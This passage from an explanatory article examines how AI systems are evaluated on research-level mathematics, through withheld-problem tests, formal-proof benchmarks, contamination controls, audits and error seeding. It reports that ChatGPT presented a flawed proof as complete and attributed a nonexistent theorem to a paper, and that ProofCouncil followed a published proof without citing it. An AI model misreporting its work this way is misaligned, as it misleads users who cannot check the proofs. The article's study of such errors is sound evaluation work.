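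Four systems then had 24 hours to solve the problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call commercial models many times and combine the results. The organisers accepted only publicly available models. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal model.

Thirty referees graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If it contained a mathematical error, the revision counted as minor only if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without another review. These are the results:

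| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

A fault in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without a solution to one problem that two other systems solved. This may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical faults also affected Momus.

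Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but only 17 of the 39 solutions passed (44 per cent). The first figure matters to someone who can run all four systems and has experts to pick out the good solutions. The 44 per cent matters more to someone who receives a single solution and can't judge it.

A passing answer wasn't always complete either. One problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil passed after proving the inequality for two families of values. It missed the range that the contributors had covered, and even they had not settled every case.

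### Where the referees found errors

The referees often found the hardest step missing or wrong, and three of the errors were extrapolation errors:

- One problem was a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. Momus used a published theorem by Richard Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem. His theorem is about paper that bends without stretching, but the problem allowed some lengths to change.
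- In a problem about an equation with random noise, ChatGPT used a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. This is like concluding that every number between 0 and 1 is irrational because a number picked at random almost certainly is.
- In a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence in algebra), ProofCouncil relied on a general fact and cited two sources for it. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

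The error about "almost everywhere" came at the key step, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding it. ChatGPT presented this proof as complete, while two of the other systems reported gaps in theirs. The referees think ProofCouncil's general fact is probably true, but they spent a lot of time on it and agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

Looking up the cited sources would have been enough to catch some of the other errors. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem.

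An evaluation can withhold a problem's solution and still leave the method available to the models. Three systems solved the Möbius band problem by adapting Schwartz's earlier proof, and ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places without citing it. Schwartz had written beforehand that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that without it one might need years. These three solutions are therefore good evidence that models can adapt a known argument, but much weaker evidence that they could have found it themselves.

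First Proof can't measure errors on problems that may have no short proof, because every problem in the batch had one. The referees could compare the submissions with a known solution, which nobody can do for an open problem. No one measured how many errors the referees missed.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives results from a third batch of ten problems, whose solutions came out on 14 October 2026. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems, so three of its five submissions were correct. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for declining, so declining could score higher than submitting a bad proof. ProofCouncil's improvement since June may be real, but the problems were different and may have been easier.

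### Open problems with a fixed budget

Such tests may soon be too easy to be informative if systems can already solve nine out of ten withheld problems. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 conjectures that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Bloom chose them from his website and considered them among the hardest and most interesting there. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and Comparator checks the proof.

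A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. GPT-6 Astra scored 70 per cent in the third batch of First Proof. That score was a poor guide to performance on famous open problems, although the two tests also differ in their budgets and in whether they require Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom later gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different settings. It settled three more conjectures, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Adamczewski and Bloom left these results out of the score because the other models did not get the same extra attempts.

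Extra attempts would raise almost any model's total. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the additional conjectures in only one of three attempts each. A model that solves a problem a third of the time has about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts. Comparing "five out of 68" with the other models' zeros would therefore reflect differences in budget as much as differences between models. Adamczewski and Bloom even excluded a success from the main run, because GPT-6 Astra's prices were higher than they had assumed and the solution had cost $405.

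The extra attempts help show whether the two original successes were lucky. If two equally good models solve two problems between them, a given model will get both successes a quarter of the time, so a score of two to zero is weak evidence that one model is better. But GPT-6 Astra solved one of those problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, so chance is a poor explanation for its successes.

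Requiring formal proof makes it very unlikely that a wrong proof counts as a success, but it also makes the test a poor measure of how often a model would mislead someone. The remaining 97 per cent is not an error rate, because a model gets zero whether it reports that it is stuck or would have given its user a persuasive false proof. A model can also get zero after finding a correct argument, if it can't translate the argument into Lean within the budget.

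### Solving a problem again after someone has solved it

An open problem may have no solution that current methods can reach, so a failure is hard to interpret. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, instead use problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and that someone has since solved. They tested seven AI agents on 40 of these problems, with three hours per attempt and a Lean proof required. The agents worked under three conditions:

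| What the agent could consult | Problems solved, from worst to best result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 7 of 40 |
| Sources as they stood before 6 January 2026 | 0 to 5 of 40 |
| The live web | 1 to 27 of 40 |

The agents solved far more problems with the live web because they could look up the answers. In 167 of the 181 successes with web access, the agent had fetched a page with the published solution. The agents failed to solve one Erdős problem in all 28 attempts without the live web, but solved it in 11 of 14 attempts with it, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread. Someone who saw only the live-web results might have thought the agents were better at mathematics than they were.

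Even without web access, a model may have learned the solution during training. In the full collection of 110 recently solved problems, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics in 55 cases, and a newer model from the same company may have learned from that system's work. Yao and colleagues therefore report a second score for each model, which excludes problems that a related model solved and problems whose solutions appeared before the model's training data ended. Without the web, GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven of 40 problems, including four of the 15 that met these stricter conditions.

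The score also depends on how the researchers run the agent. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models could stop at any time, they usually quit within minutes. When Yao's group made the agents continue, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from no solutions to four, and GPT-6.1 Sol from two to seven.

Most of the successes without the live web were on easier problems. Three problems with short solutions accounted for 44 of the 53 successes, while the agents solved only one of the 21 most important problems, once. Each of the 40 problems was solved by someone within about nine months, so they may be easier than those that remain open. Like *FrontierMath Erdős*, this test counts verified proofs and doesn't measure how often a model gives a wrong answer.

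### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can rule out contamination more thoroughly by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about things discovered later. The researchers know the answers, although none of the experts who wrote the training text did.

For example, suppose a model has read nothing written after 1870. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune because its gravity disturbed the orbit of Uranus. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, suggested that another unseen planet was responsible. No such planet exists, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

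If a model limited to the knowledge of 1870 explains Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, it has made an extrapolation error that nobody at the time could have recognised. With several hundred such questions, researchers could measure how often the model is wrong and check whether its confidence, a consistency test or a model judge would have given any warning.

This design has two problems. Old text is hard to date, because a scan of an 1860 book may include a modern introduction. Much less text survives from before 1870 than a current model trains on, so a model trained on it would be weaker, and its error rate might not apply to current models.

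The questions can also leak information. The researchers know that Mercury's orbit mattered, but an astronomer in 1870 would have seen it as one small discrepancy among many. Asking whether Newton's law might need replacing gives away much of the answer. The researchers can only use questions that people have since answered, so the results may be better than they would be on questions that are still open.

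### Testing a check on harder questions

Researchers can also measure how well a check, such as a model judge, holds up as questions get harder. They adjust the check on easy questions, stop changing it, and then test it on harder questions with known answers. The results might look like this for 1,000 answers at each level:

| Questions | Correct answers submitted | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision |
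|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 800 | 720 (90%) | 10 (5%) | 99% |
| University | 600 | 510 (85%) | 40 (10%) | 93% |
| Unpublished research | 300 | 225 (75%) | 140 (20%) | 62% |

The lower base rate explains part of the fall in precision. But if the check still passed 90 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, its precision on the research questions would be 89 per cent, so most of the drop to 62 per cent comes from the check performing worse on these questions. A test on school questions alone would not have revealed this.

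The table has no row for open questions, and filling one in requires a guess. The share of wrong answers that pass doubles at each step, from 5 to 10 to 20 per cent, so it might be 40 per cent for open questions, or it might stay at 20. If 100 of 1,000 answers to open questions are correct and 65 of those pass, the precision is 15 per cent if 40 per cent of the wrong answers pass, and 27 per cent if 20 per cent do. Assuming that the doubling continues could be the same mistake as predicting 32 regions for six points on a circle, when there are at most 31.

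It is also hard to decide which questions are more difficult. The contributors to First Proof's second batch described how long some of their problems had taken them:

| Subject | Time the contributors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Geometry | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| Random equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
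| Lattices | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The problem that took people longest was far from the hardest for the models, though five problems are too few to establish a pattern. If researchers rank questions by human effort, a check may look reliable on the highest-ranked questions because they happen to suit the models.

Jenne and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Pro the conjectures that remained unsolved after two attempts, and it claimed to settle 17 of them. A copy of the same model reviewed these claims and accepted all 17, whereas the reviewers had accepted only 80 to 85 per cent of the claims from the first two attempts. Perhaps the stronger model made fewer mistakes, or perhaps its mistakes were ones that a copy of the same model tends to miss. Finding out would require testing the reviewer on equally hard problems with known answers.

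### Checking a random sample

If experts can check some of the answers, a user can also estimate the error rate directly from a random sample. Referees would need years to check all of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in depth, but checking a random 60 for 20 hours each would take 1,200 hours.

Suppose they find nothing wrong in any of the 60. If 5 per cent of the manuscripts were wrong, a randomly chosen one would be right with probability 0.95, and all 60 would be right with probability

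0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A clean result would therefore be unlikely if the error rate were 5 per cent or more, so the referees can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 5 per cent. After n checks without an error, the upper limit is about 3/n, so they would have to check about 300 manuscripts without finding an error to lower it to 1 per cent. If they found one error among the 60, the limit would rise to about 8 per cent.

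Even an upper limit of 5 per cent allows about 36 wrong manuscripts among the 722, and the audit doesn't show which ones they are. But it does put an upper limit on the error rate of the whole collection, which the early withdrawals can't do.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random. Suppose 400 of the manuscripts are short and 1 per cent of them are wrong, while 322 are long and 30 per cent of those are wrong. If the referees pick 60 short ones to save time, they have a 55 per cent chance of finding no errors and reporting an error rate below 5 per cent, although the rate for the whole collection is about 14 per cent.

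Referees might also save time by reading related manuscripts together. If they draw 20 groups of three at random and the manuscripts in each group share a crucial step, they may in effect have made only 20 checks. The upper limit is then about 14 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the referees notice every wrong manuscript they read. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 60 manuscripts supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 10 per cent, not 5. If the errors are of a kind that referees never notice, the audit sets no limit. Even a perfect audit applies only to the collection it sampled, because the next model may make different errors on harder problems.

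### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Evaluators can find out how many errors reviewers miss by secretly inserting errors into the material the reviewers are checking. Software testers call this error seeding.

Suppose an organiser plants 20 errors in a set of proofs. The reviewers find 16 of them (80 per cent), along with 40 real errors. If they also found 80 per cent of the real errors, the total number of real errors is

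40 / 0.8 = 50

and about ten are still in the proofs. This estimate is rough because 20 planted errors are not many. If the reviewers' true detection rate were anywhere between 56 and 94 per cent, finding 16 out of 20 would not be surprising, so there could be anywhere from about 42 to 71 real errors.

The method depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. A plus sign changed to a minus sign is easy to plant but also easy to spot. If reviewers find 80 per cent of such errors and 40 real ones, the organiser would calculate that they have also found 80 per cent of the real errors and that ten remain. But if they have found only 40 per cent of the real errors, there are about 100, and 60 remain.

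Sorting the errors by type can improve the estimate. Suppose 12 of the planted errors are slips in calculation and the reviewers find all of them, while the other eight are results applied outside their range and the reviewers find four. Of the 40 real errors they find, ten are slips and 30 are results applied outside their range. Since they find only half of the planted errors of the second type, the estimate becomes 10 + 60 = 70 real errors, 20 more than when all errors are treated alike.

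Researchers can also test model judges with flawed proofs. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a judge that scores a proof by how much work it needs to become correct. The paper reports that the judge gave a flawed proof a higher score than a sound comparison proof 81 per cent of the time. This shows that the judge has some ability to rank proofs, but it doesn't show how many errors the judge would miss in a new set of proofs.

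The best source of realistic planted errors is probably errors that models have made. First Proof published its submissions together with the referees' reports, so an organiser could copy the mistake about "almost everywhere" into another proof and see whether reviewers notice it. But organisers can only plant errors that some referee found, and reviewers who do well on those may still overlook errors that every referee missed.
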